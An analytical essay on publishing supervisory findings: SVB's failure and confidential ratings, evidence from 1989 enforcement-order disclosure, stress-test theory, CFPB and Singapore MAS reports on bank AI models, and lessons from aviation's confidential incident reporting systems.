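Investors could have worked out much of SVB's position from public filings. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, against an average of 41% at other large banks, and securities made up 55% of its assets, against 25%. The filings also disclosed its growing unrealized losses. Bets against its shares began to rise in April 2022. But 23 of the 24 stock analysts covering the company rated it "buy" or "hold" on March 1, 2023, and its credit ratings had been stable for years.

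On March 8, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

Outsiders could not see the 31 findings or the model changes, and they did not know that supervisors had lowered the bank's overall CAMELS rating from two to three in August 2022. Keeping this secret did not prevent a run, though it may have delayed one. If the Federal Reserve had published the August downgrade, uninsured depositors might have withdrawn their money seven months earlier, or investors might have forced the bank to raise capital while it still had time. Which was more likely cannot be determined from the review.

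Secrecy also limited what the Federal Reserve could do. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. According to the ABA Banking Journal, senior officials considered removing Becker after discussing a downgrade, but decided against it because his removal might reveal confidential supervisory information and alert the market to the bank's decline.

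### What emerged only after the failure

Much of what the public learned was about the supervisors. Examiners had seen the breaches of SVB's interest-rate limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They left several of their concerns about interest-rate risk out of their formal findings or passed them on only as advice. Supervisors postponed a full interest-rate examination to the third quarter of 2023. In November 2022 they planned to lower SVB's rating for market risk, but the bank failed before they sent the letter. The enforcement agreement they had begun planning around August 2022 was still a draft when the bank failed.

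Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them. Hours spent supervising SVB fell between 2017 and 2019, while the bank was growing quickly. Yet from 2019 to 2022, the Board's staff rated the San Francisco branch's supervision of banks like SVB "Strong" or "Effective" every year. Supervisors' internal checks did not reveal the problem, which supports critics who want outsiders to be able to judge supervision.

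The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that the reviewers worked with hindsight and had less than seven weeks for the review. The case also provides very little evidence about how disclosure affects banks' candor. SVB had already failed, so it had nothing left to protect, and the Federal Reserve released the documents too late for the review to record whether other banks became more guarded afterward.

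### The 1989 law on enforcement orders

Since 1966, US bank regulators have been able to issue formal enforcement orders, which require a bank to correct serious problems such as too little capital or poor control of its lending. The regulators kept these orders secret for more than two decades. In 1985 the FDIC proposed to publish them, but banks warned that publication could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters it received supported the proposal. After a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, which specialized in home loans, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which required regulators to publish final orders from August 1989.

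*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) studied what changed. The main difficulty was finding orders that had been secret. FIRREA also required regulators to publish a notice when they ended an order. For orders issued before the law, the notice revealed the bank's name and the original date. A draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), explained that requests to the FDIC and the National Archives for the original orders had failed. Kleymenova and Tomy later collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 at the National Archives and compared the secret orders with those that regulators published between 1989 and 1997.

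After the law, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner, and relied more on weaknesses that outsiders could see, such as unpaid loans. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, which summarizes a later version of the study, reports that a bank with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with few (at the 25th) before the law, and 1.75 times as likely afterward. In the 2019 draft, the ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.81. Both versions show an increase, but its size is less certain.

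The effects were stronger in counties with higher newspaper circulation, where regulators were 40% more likely to issue an order than before the law and acted 31% faster. Kleymenova and Tomy interpret this as regulators protecting their reputations.

Publication made the orders 46% longer on average, with more boilerplate, and readers needed another 5.5 years of education to understand them. This partly supports the OCC's fear that publicity would make criticism less meaningful, though the regulators did not become more lenient. A firm looking for technical lessons may learn less from a longer order full of standard phrases.

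Depositors reacted to publication, though less strongly than the banks had feared. The 2019 draft estimated that publishing an order reduced a bank's total deposits by 3.2% to 7%, compared with banks that received secret orders. Uninsured deposits also fell, especially when newspapers covered the order. Banks that received a published order were 36% to 45% more likely to fail, and those that failed did so nearly nine months earlier, even though their capital ratios had improved. Failing sooner can have a benefit, because a hopeless bank can lose more money the longer it stays open.

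These comparisons have limitations. An order that began and ended before August 1989 produced no public notice, so the sample probably misses some secret orders and exaggerates the later increase. To limit this, the 2019 draft used only the last four years before the law, because orders typically lasted two to four years. A bank that failed under a secret order before the law would also have left no notice, which could make failure under secrecy look rarer than it was. FIRREA also gave regulators stronger powers, and it took effect during the savings and loan crisis. Kleymenova and Tomy tested for the effects of the crisis and of competition from savings institutions, and their results held.

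The study measures what regulators did and where depositors put their money, but not how candid banks were with examiners. The greater reliance on visible weaknesses could mean that banks had begun to tell examiners less, leaving examiners with the public figures. It could also mean that regulators preferred evidence that would convince outsiders. The newspaper result fits better with regulators' concern for their reputations, but a bank in a county with many newspaper readers also has more reason to hide bad news.

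FIRREA was a limited test because it left examination reports secret. A bank could still admit a fault privately, and the public would hear of it only if it led to a formal order. In the decision rule for reporting, *d* is the chance that the public learns the firm's name. The law raised *d* mainly for banks in serious trouble.

Critics of the law predicted at the time that it would cause bank runs and make examiners less forthcoming, which is the main argument for keeping examination findings secret. Willardson and Brunmeier (2006) reviewed these predictions in *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. They saw no sign that regulators had misused their new powers, but noted that much of the evidence needed to test the predictions was still confidential.

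Publicity also affected the form of enforcement. Willardson and Brunmeier found that banks prefer a "written agreement" to a "cease and desist order" because the first sounds like cooperation, even though regulators can enforce and must publish both. Regulators can avoid publication by using an informal action, which FIRREA does not cover. The draft agreement with SVB was informal, so the public would probably not have seen it even if the supervisors had finished it in time.

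### Stress tests and the case for partial disclosure

Unlike routine examinations, stress tests are run partly to inform the market, which is why Prescott and Slivinski accepted publishing their results. For the 2009 test, regulators published each bank's projected losses by type of asset and any capital shortfall. According to Dogra and Rhee (2017), one goal of such tests is to make investors less uncertain about future losses and so more willing to invest.

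*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) sets out the theoretical arguments for and against publication. Publication can discipline banks, because investors can demand better terms from risky ones, and supervisors, because outsiders can see whether they are doing their job. But banks may make poor decisions to look good on the test, and investors may overreact to bad results. Traders may also do less research of their own, which would leave supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

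Publication can also stop banks from sharing risk with one another, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Goldstein and Leitner (2018) modeled this problem in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten banks each hold an asset of uncertain value, and to survive, each must sell its asset for at least $1 billion. Investors pay what they expect the asset to be worth.

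In normal times, five of the assets are worth $1.2 billion on average and the other five $0.9 billion. Investors who cannot tell them apart will pay $1.05 billion for any of them, so all ten banks survive. If the regulator publishes which banks are weak, those five can raise only $0.9 billion and fail.

In bad times, the weaker assets are worth only $0.6 billion. The average across all the banks is then $0.9 billion, so no bank can raise enough money under complete secrecy. Full disclosure saves the five strong banks. The regulator can save seven by giving a "pass" to those five and two of the weak ones, because the seven banks' assets are worth about $1.03 billion on average. Investors who know how the regulator awards passes still pay a fair price on average.

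| Disclosure | Survivors in normal times | Survivors in bad times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Pass for the strong banks and two weak ones | 7 | 7 |
| Full | 5 | 5 |

An earlier version of Goldstein and Leitner's paper concluded that, in general, no disclosure is best in normal times and partial disclosure is best in bad times. In the final version, the best policy depends on the conditions and is sometimes complicated. The argument against disclosure depends on investors learning which bank is weak, so it gives little reason to withhold an account of a faulty credit model that doesn't identify the bank.

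Goldstein and Sapra concluded that publishing stress-test results does good overall because it promotes financial stability, even if it makes some individual banks behave less efficiently. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests*, they advised publishing each bank's exposures in detail but keeping the test models secret, so that banks could not "study to the test." Leitner and Williams (2017), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, challenged the advice to keep the models secret. A bank that does not know how the test will treat an investment may avoid that investment even when it would benefit society, so secrecy can do more harm than good.

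These theoretical results identify possible effects but do not measure their size. The fall in deposits that Kleymenova and Tomy found is a poor guide to how markets react to stress tests, because an enforcement order is always bad news, while a stress test can clear a bank. A related argument is that withholding results is itself a bad signal. When the Federal Reserve planned to limit what it published about individual banks in June 2020, during the pandemic, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti warned in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would weaken the tests' credibility.

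The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to its stress test on September 30, which it said were meant to make the test more transparent and publicly accountable and the related capital requirements less volatile. The announcement does not cover routine examinations, so it provides no direct evidence about what banks would tell examiners if findings became public.

### Which findings reach the public

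The Federal Reserve released SVB's file because the bank had collapsed. The law also requires an inspector general to review a bank's supervision when its failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), produced under this rule, put the estimated loss at about $16.1 billion. No comparable review follows when an examiner finds a dangerous fault and the bank corrects it.

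This selection makes it impossible to calculate how often supervision succeeds. Suppose examiners find unreliable models at 100 banks, 98 banks fix them and two fail. The public sees two detailed accounts of supervisors who acted too slowly. It would see the same two accounts if examiners had found unreliable models at only four banks and two had failed. SVB's file is good evidence of how supervision can go wrong, but not of how often it does or whether secrecy helped examiners at the other banks.

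Published enforcement orders include banks that recovered but leave out the faults that examiners resolved privately, so changes in the number of orders are hard to interpret. Conversable Economist's *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve's enforcement actions fell sharply in 2020 and continued to decline under presidents of both parties. Banks may have become safer, or supervisors may have become less watchful. The 1989 evidence supports the narrower conclusion that regulators act sooner when the public can see their orders, and that some depositors leave the banks named in them.

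Stress tests avoid much of this selection problem because regulators publish the results of banks that do well and banks that do badly. These tests also show that regulators can publish some supervisory results by name and still conduct confidential examinations. But regulators decide in advance what to test, so they would find a fault like the misread employment field only if they had thought to look for it.

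## What bank supervisors have published about AI

Bank supervisors can publish what they learn about a faulty model without naming the bank. Two have published detailed accounts of AI. In December 2024 Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), described how banks there manage AI. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which examines large banks and other lenders for compliance with consumer law, described faults in lenders' credit models. Other lenders could learn from both accounts, but an applicant who was refused credit could not use either to find out whether a faulty model was to blame.

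### What the CFPB found in credit models

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition of a series that summarizes examiners' work, reports findings from examinations of credit card and car lenders, some of whose scoring models used machine learning. Examiners were checking compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. The Act also requires lenders to give specific reasons to applicants they refuse.

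At the card lenders, Black and Hispanic applicants had worse approval and pricing outcomes than white applicants. The scoring models contributed to the gaps in several card products. The lenders had not searched adequately for alternative models that would work as well with less effect on these groups.

CFPB staff then searched for alternatives themselves, using open-source methods that automatically adjust a model to reduce bias, without changing the lender's credit strategy or machine-learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a possible alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predict about as well as the original.

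The CFPB did not specify the methods, but one common approach changes what the training process minimizes, from the prediction error alone to

L + λG

Here L is the prediction error, G is the gap in outcomes between groups, and λ is the weight on the gap. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary model, and raising it gives a series of candidate models with smaller gaps and usually somewhat larger errors.

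In an invented example, a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Given one borrower who will default and one who will not, it picks the riskier one 80% of the time. A possible replacement approves 58% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84, and picks the riskier borrower 79.5% of the time. The lender must then decide whether its business needs the extra half a percentage point of accuracy.

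Examiners told the card lenders to test their models for disparities, document the business need that each model served, and set benchmarks for judging whether it met that need. The lenders also had to record how the alternatives performed and why they chose the model they used. They had begun to do this by the time the CFPB published its findings.

Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand input variables, many of them not traditionally used in credit scoring. The lenders had no adequate process for checking variables before use to see whether they might act as proxies for race or another protected characteristic. They kept any variable that seemed to improve a model's accuracy, without measuring by how much. Examiners told them to review variables before using them and to look for less discriminatory models.

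Examiners also found that car lenders had not verified their method for choosing the reasons in refusal letters, and ordered them to test it. This finding is the closest to the credit card case. A bank that compared a sample of its letters with the applications might have noticed that many refused applicants had left a field blank.

### Who could use the CFPB's findings

To disguise the lenders, the CFPB generally wrote "institutions" in the plural, even where a finding might concern only one. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fault occurred at one lender or across the market. The CFPB also gave no names, no number of lenders and no date more exact than "recent."

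Another lender could still act on much of this by running the same kind of search for alternatives, reviewing its inputs and testing its refusal letters. Financial Services Perspectives' *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025), written by lawyers for the industry, presented the edition as "critical industry reminders." The findings reached people who advise lenders, but this does not show that any lender changed a model. A lender that bought its model could not tell whether the CFPB had criticized the same product, because the edition named no vendors.

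A refused applicant could not learn from the edition whether their own lender was involved, how many people the models had affected, or whether anyone would reconsider their application.

The CFPB also omitted the size of the disparities and how far the alternative models reduced them. The candor argument is a good reason to withhold a lender's name but a much weaker reason to withhold these figures. If the examiners had reviewed several lenders, a range covering all the models would have been hard to trace to any one of them. It would also have helped other lenders judge whether searching for alternative models was worth the expense.

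The findings were also provisional. The CFPB warned that its enforcement staff might uncover facts that changed its conclusions about violations.

### What Singapore's regulator learned from its banks

MAS reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 to gather good practices for the rest of the industry, and published them in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). It did not name the banks or say how many it reviewed, and attributed practices to "most banks," "a few banks" or "one bank."

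Most banks in the paper kept an inventory of their AI that recorded each model's purpose, approved uses, data dependencies and responsible staff. Some required developers who wanted a complex model to build a simpler "challenger" and show that the complex one performed better. All the banks monitored their models after release, and some set one threshold for an early warning and another for retraining or replacing the model.

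One measure that MAS mentions, the population stability index, shows how monitoring could catch the fault with blank employment fields. The index compares the distribution of a variable in two periods. Its standard formula is

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of applicants in category i in the earlier period and aᵢ is the share in the later one. Suppose that the bank's system classed 5% of applicants as unemployed before the update and 15% afterward. The index is then 0.10 × ln(3) + (−0.10) × ln(0.85/0.95), or about 0.12. A common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.1. But the bank would have to monitor the variable after the software had processed it, because the share of applicants who left the field blank had not changed.

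Most banks had arranged for outside vendors to notify them of new versions of AI models, but a vendor might not report a change it considered immaterial. Some banks therefore added a notification clause to their contracts. MAS also warned that many financial firms might come to depend on the same underlying generative AI models.

Most of the banks had a system for tracking AI incidents from discovery to resolution, but MAS did not describe any incidents. It mentioned weaknesses only in passing, such as the few banks that kept their AI inventories in spreadsheets, which can easily become outdated.

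Another bank would find it hard to tell from the paper which practices work. For example, one bank required independent validation of all its AI, while most of the others required it only for higher-risk systems and let the developers' colleagues review the rest. Without data on the faults each approach caught or missed, another bank cannot judge whether the stricter one is worth the cost. Customers would learn even less, since the paper discusses harm to them only as a possibility.

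| | CFPB, January 2025 | MAS, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Unnamed and uncounted | Unnamed and uncounted |
| Models | Credit scoring for cards and car loans; no vendors | Many uses and techniques, not linked to particular banks |
| Failures | Described in general terms | None described |
| People affected | No figures | No figures |
| Harm | Worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants; size omitted | Possible harms only |
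| Remedy | What examiners ordered | What other banks do |

MAS turned its observations into expectations for the whole industry. It consulted on guidelines that built on the 2024 review, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. It issued the final version on October 7, 2026, and the requirements take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, which can carry out tasks with limited supervision.

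In March 2026 Singapore's MAS also released a handbook developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore's MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* reported that the accompanying case studies cover lessons firms learned and difficulties they had putting controls into practice. These could fill some of the gaps in the 2024 paper, though firms have little reason to volunteer their most embarrassing cases.

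### Whether the CFPB still publishes findings

By mid-2026 it was unclear whether *Supervisory Highlights* would appear again. Ncontracts, a company that sells compliance software, reported that the CFPB had deleted material from its own website. In June, four Democratic senators asked the acting director, Russell Vought, who had authorized the deletions and whether the CFPB would continue the series. They expected an answer by July 2, but Ncontracts had seen no public reply when it wrote. It advised banks to save any old editions they needed.

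The Federal Register, the government's official journal, has printed some editions, including the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 37 (Winter 2024)* (2025), so readers do not depend on the CFPB's website for them.

The CFPB has also reduced the examinations that produced its findings. Its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) described examinations as "significantly scaled down" and reported that the agency had closed nearly 1,500 supervisory actions, or 76% of the total. The agency planned fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, according to press reports summarized in Orrick's *CFPB reportedly set to resume virtual examinations* (2026). It had averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024. The two figures may be defined somewhat differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

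The CFPB (2025) requires its examiners to read a pledge aloud to each firm. In it, the agency promises to focus on pressing threats to consumers, especially service members and veterans, and on areas clearly within its legal authority. It also promises to avoid duplicating work where possible. Mondaq's *CFPB Examiner Humility Pledge and Funds Woes* (2025) quotes further commitments to look for "tangible and identifiable consumer harm" and not to require "expansive data sets."

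These priorities would make it hard to repeat the 2025 work on credit models. CFPB staff found the disparities through statistical analysis and then built alternative models to compare with the lenders' own, which probably required a lot of data. The agency now prioritizes intentional discrimination, but a model can produce a disparity that nobody intended.

### What US bank examiners now look for

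On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC also narrowed their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The revised guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI. The Federal Reserve's Bowman (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that it now applies narrowly to "traditional models and basic AI applications."

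The guidance would probably still cover the model in the credit card case, but probably not a chatbot that gives customers wrong advice about refunds or an agent that wrongly closes their accounts. Banks must still manage such chatbots and agents, and Bowman expects them to rely on other risk-management and governance practices. But examiners can no longer use the model risk guidance as a common standard for judging these systems.

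Bowman explained the change by saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach. The second reason is plausible, because a bank can compare a credit score with whether the borrower repaid but has no such simple check for a chatbot's summary of a complaint. MAS noted the same difficulty in 2024. It has nonetheless included generative AI in its guidelines, and it plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

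The other changes affect which faults examiners pursue. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalized rules that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the rules also limit "lookbacks," generally meaning reviews of a bank's past conduct or transactions. In the credit card case, a bank would use a lookback to identify the 3,000 people it had wrongly refused.

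On December 4 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the agencies' standards, completed the first comprehensive revision of the CAMELS ratings in 30 years. The new version keeps the six components but bases the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition. The FFIEC (2026) recommended that its member agencies adopt it. It also said the revision would make the ratings more transparent, by which it meant clearer criteria. Its announcement does not mention publishing any bank's rating.

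The agencies' main reason for narrowing examinations is that supervisors should concentrate on what makes banks fail. Bowman said the Federal Reserve was giving priority to such matters. Silicon Valley Bank's file offers some support for this view, because only one of its 31 open findings dealt specifically with interest-rate risk. But examiners had also criticized the bank's models and risk management, and these faults contributed to the failure even though some might not have looked like material financial risks at first.

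A fault that harms many customers can cost a bank very little. If each of the 3,000 wrongly refused applicants would have earned the bank $200 a year, the fault cost it $600,000 a year. That loss would hardly affect a bank with billions of dollars in assets, so an examiner looking for material financial risk might reasonably ignore the fault. A consumer protection examiner would have more reason to pursue it, but the CFPB now conducts far fewer examinations.

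### Do narrower examinations leave less to publish?

It seems natural to infer that narrower examinations will produce fewer AI findings for regulators to publish. A simple model shows what this depends on:

published findings = E × a × f × p

The number of published AI findings is *E* × *a* × *f* × *p*, where *E* is the number of examinations, *a* is the share that cover AI, *f* is the average number of AI faults examiners record in each of those, and *p* is the share of these faults the agency publishes. With invented values of *a* = 0.05, *f* = 2 and *p* = 0.5, 600 examinations produce 30 published findings. With 70 examinations, the number falls to 3.5, unless examiners choose their targets much better. To get back to 30, they would have to record more than eight times as many AI faults per examination.

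The inference is fairly strong for the CFPB, which has reduced the number of its examinations and the data it asks for. It is weaker for the three bank regulators because they have changed what examiners focus on, and an examiner with fewer minor matters to write up might spend more time on an AI system that could seriously damage the bank. Comparing the number of AI findings before and after the changes would test the inference directly, but neither Bowman's speech nor the FFIEC's announcement gives those numbers.

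The value of *p* matters more than the rest of the formula, because if an agency publishes nothing, the public learns no more from 600 examinations than from 70. Narrower examinations still have drawbacks. Examiners cannot make a bank correct a fault they never look for, and the agency would have less to publish if it later decided to do so.

### AI and security flaws at banks

In 2026 regulators spoke publicly about the danger that AI would find security flaws in banks' systems. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding such flaws. In April the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called the largest banks together to discuss it. Bowman said the model could help banks find and fix their own weaknesses, or help attackers exploit them. Banks of all sizes had told regulators they were worried about getting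 access to it.

In September, Bowman said that bank boards and managers should actively help prevent cyber incidents, but that supervisors should tailor their oversight to each bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: AI cyber threats need "proactive risk management"*). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) formed a task force in July to prepare defenses, according to CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026).

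These were general warnings. In the speech on Mythos, Bowman did not describe any flaw that AI had found at a bank, or say how many it had found or how long banks took to repair them. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for credit models, because a description of an unrepaired flaw could help a criminal break in. Most of that justification disappears once banks have repaired the flaw.

Banks may learn more in private than supervisors publish. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) reports that regulators send confidential advisories about incidents to banks' senior risk and security officers, often with sensitive details removed. The advisories could spread a lesson quickly among banks, but they rarely become public, which excludes researchers, customers and anyone who builds similar systems outside finance.

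International work has so far concentrated on successful uses of AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, is preparing a report on sound practices for adopting AI. Bowman, who chairs the committee responsible, expected a draft to be released for comment in the third quarter of 2026. She said the report would cover benefits and challenges and include examples of successful deployment. *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in July she described her work with foreign regulators as an effort to emphasize innovation in banking. Examples of failed deployments would be at least as useful to a bank trying to avoid similar failures.

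### A proposed global database

Gupta and colleagues want regulators to share information about AI failures through a global database of AI incidents in financial markets. They searched regulators' websites for incidents since 2010 and found 20 trading errors that they attributed to AI-driven systems. None of the 20 appeared in the four public AI incident databases they checked, including the AI Incident Database. The cases were already public, so secrecy does not explain why the databases missed them.

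Only regulators would submit reports to the database, part of which would be public. It would cover trades by AI systems that moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. Each report would have 15 fields, including the region, the type of investment, the type of AI system, and whether a human was overseeing it. Prices and volumes would appear as percentages. The database would leave out all dates and times to protect firms.

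This protection may be weaker than it looks. One sample record, generated by software, describes a derivatives incident in Europe, the Middle East or Africa with a price range of 14.5%. Price histories are widely available, so a trader could search for matching days and might identify the incident, and then perhaps the firm. Wider ranges would reduce this risk, and Gupta and colleagues suggest them as an option for trading volumes.

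Leaving out the dates also makes the database less useful, because regulators could not see whether incidents had become more common or whether a new rule had reduced them. Gupta and colleagues propose using the database for early warnings, which are hard to produce from undated records. They acknowledge that the omission complicates a standard statistical test of whether one series of events helps predict another.

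The biggest difficulty is getting regulators to contribute. The database would be most valuable if it contained the reports firms make in confidence, but the proposal includes no way to compel regulators to share them. Regulators may receive more of these reports as governments regulate AI, for instance under the EU law that gives financial supervisors a role in overseeing banks' AI.

Because so few real cases were available, the researchers tested their design on 2,999 artificial records modeled on the 20 incidents. They found that the type of AI system affected trading more than the region did, but their statistical model explained only about 3% of the variation. Analysts also cannot use artificial records to find dangers that were absent from the original cases. The test shows that analysts could process records in this format, but not that they would find real risks by doing so.

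The format also has no field for what went wrong inside the AI system. A trading firm might learn that an order-routing system had failed without human oversight, but not which instruction or data had caused the failure. The fault in the credit card model would not qualify, because it did not move a market price. A short written account, like the "anonymized anecdote" that the OCC's draft rule would allow, could explain that fault better than the 15 fields.

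## Aviation: confidential reports with published lessons

Aviation has a large public collection of short written accounts of a kind that bank supervisors rarely publish. In the United States, pilots and others send confidential reports of mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, and publishes a selection of the reports with names removed.

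The system exists because one airline's lesson did not reach another. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance near Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the system's monthly newsletter, it had no way to send the details to pilots elsewhere. The second bank in the credit card case is in the same position as TWA's crew.

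The FAA began collecting reports itself in 1975 and promised to limit the penalties for people who filed them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that pilots and others had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over, and NASA began operating the system in April 1976.

### One report, step by step

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after briefly flying into restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had blocked part of a controller's message, and "remain clear" sounded like "you are cleared." No harm followed, but the same confusion could cause a collision another time.

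NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explain how NASA handles a report like this.

1. The pilot describes the event on a form, online or on paper. A strip on the form carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA stamps the date on the report, and two analysts read it within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached.
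3. If the hazard is urgent, the analysts remove the identifying details and alert whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the pilot with questions.
5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts combine reports of the same event, remove the airline's name and revealing flight details, and add the account to a public database. NASA then destroys the original.

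The report stays confidential while analysts still have questions for the pilot, and becomes anonymous once they finish. After the fifth step, NASA no longer has the pilot's name and so cannot leak it, and only the pilot has proof that he or she filed the report.

NASA cannot order anyone to correct a hazard, but its alerts sometimes lead to fixes. In 2023 it issued an alert about a confusing area of pavement at Los Angeles airport. The airport then agreed to enlarge the painted "X" that marks the area as closed to aircraft and to move the "X" nearer the runway. By April 2026 NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts.

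### What the FAA promises in return

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reporters' identities and not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It may still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller. In that case it can record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot meets four conditions:

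- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot can fail the first condition without acting deliberately. According to Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, written by a law firm, the board that hears pilots' appeals upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

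The waiver gives pilots a reason to report. Accascina could expect that a controller had seen the aircraft on radar, so staying silent risked a penalty that filing a report could remove. In the decision rule for reporting, the chance of discovery, *q*, was already high, and the waiver reduced the expected penalty after reporting, *rF*, to almost zero.

### How much the reports can show

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and had received more than 2.3 million in total by April 2026. Of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots and 266 from controllers. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of all reports enter the public database. NASA keeps only a broad classification of the rest.

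Like the totals in the AI incident databases, these numbers are a poor measure of danger. Pilots report only what they notice, so a crew that never saw the other aircraft has nothing to report. Pilots who fear a penalty also have more reason to file than pilots who don't.

At least one rise in reports probably reflected greater candor rather than more mistakes. The FAA set up a separate program for controllers, who cannot be disciplined on the basis of a report it accepts. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, found that controllers then filed far more reports, and ASRS officials thought the reports had become more candid and detailed. This is better evidence for the candor argument than a survey of what people say they would do. But the officials were judging reports to their own system, and the new program may also have made reporting easier or better known.

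### What airlines share in private

Many airline pilots also report to their employer through an Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, the airline may not use it to discipline the pilot. A federal rule, 14 CFR Part 193, protects these reports from public disclosure. The candor argument appears in the statute behind the rule, which lets the FAA withhold voluntary safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from reporting and that the information helps the agency do its job. The FAA can still release some of this information, for instance to correct a dangerous condition or to explain, without names, why a rule must change.

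Since 2007 the industry and the FAA have pooled such reports in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and combines the reports with recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million. ASIAS had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Participants can request aggregated data and compare themselves with others, but the public cannot search the pooled data.

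Even the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes, has limited access to ASIAS information. Under a 2012 agreement described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), it may ask ASIAS only for information about specific US airline accidents. The program's executive board must approve each request and any publication of the answer. Bank regulators' 2026 proposals would produce a similar result, with more sharing inside the industry and little with outsiders.

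### Europe's duty to report

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, combines compulsory reporting with protection for the reporter. Pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other workers must report listed events that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to notify the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send its first analysis within 30 days and, in principle, its final analysis within three months. Workers can report other hazards voluntarily.

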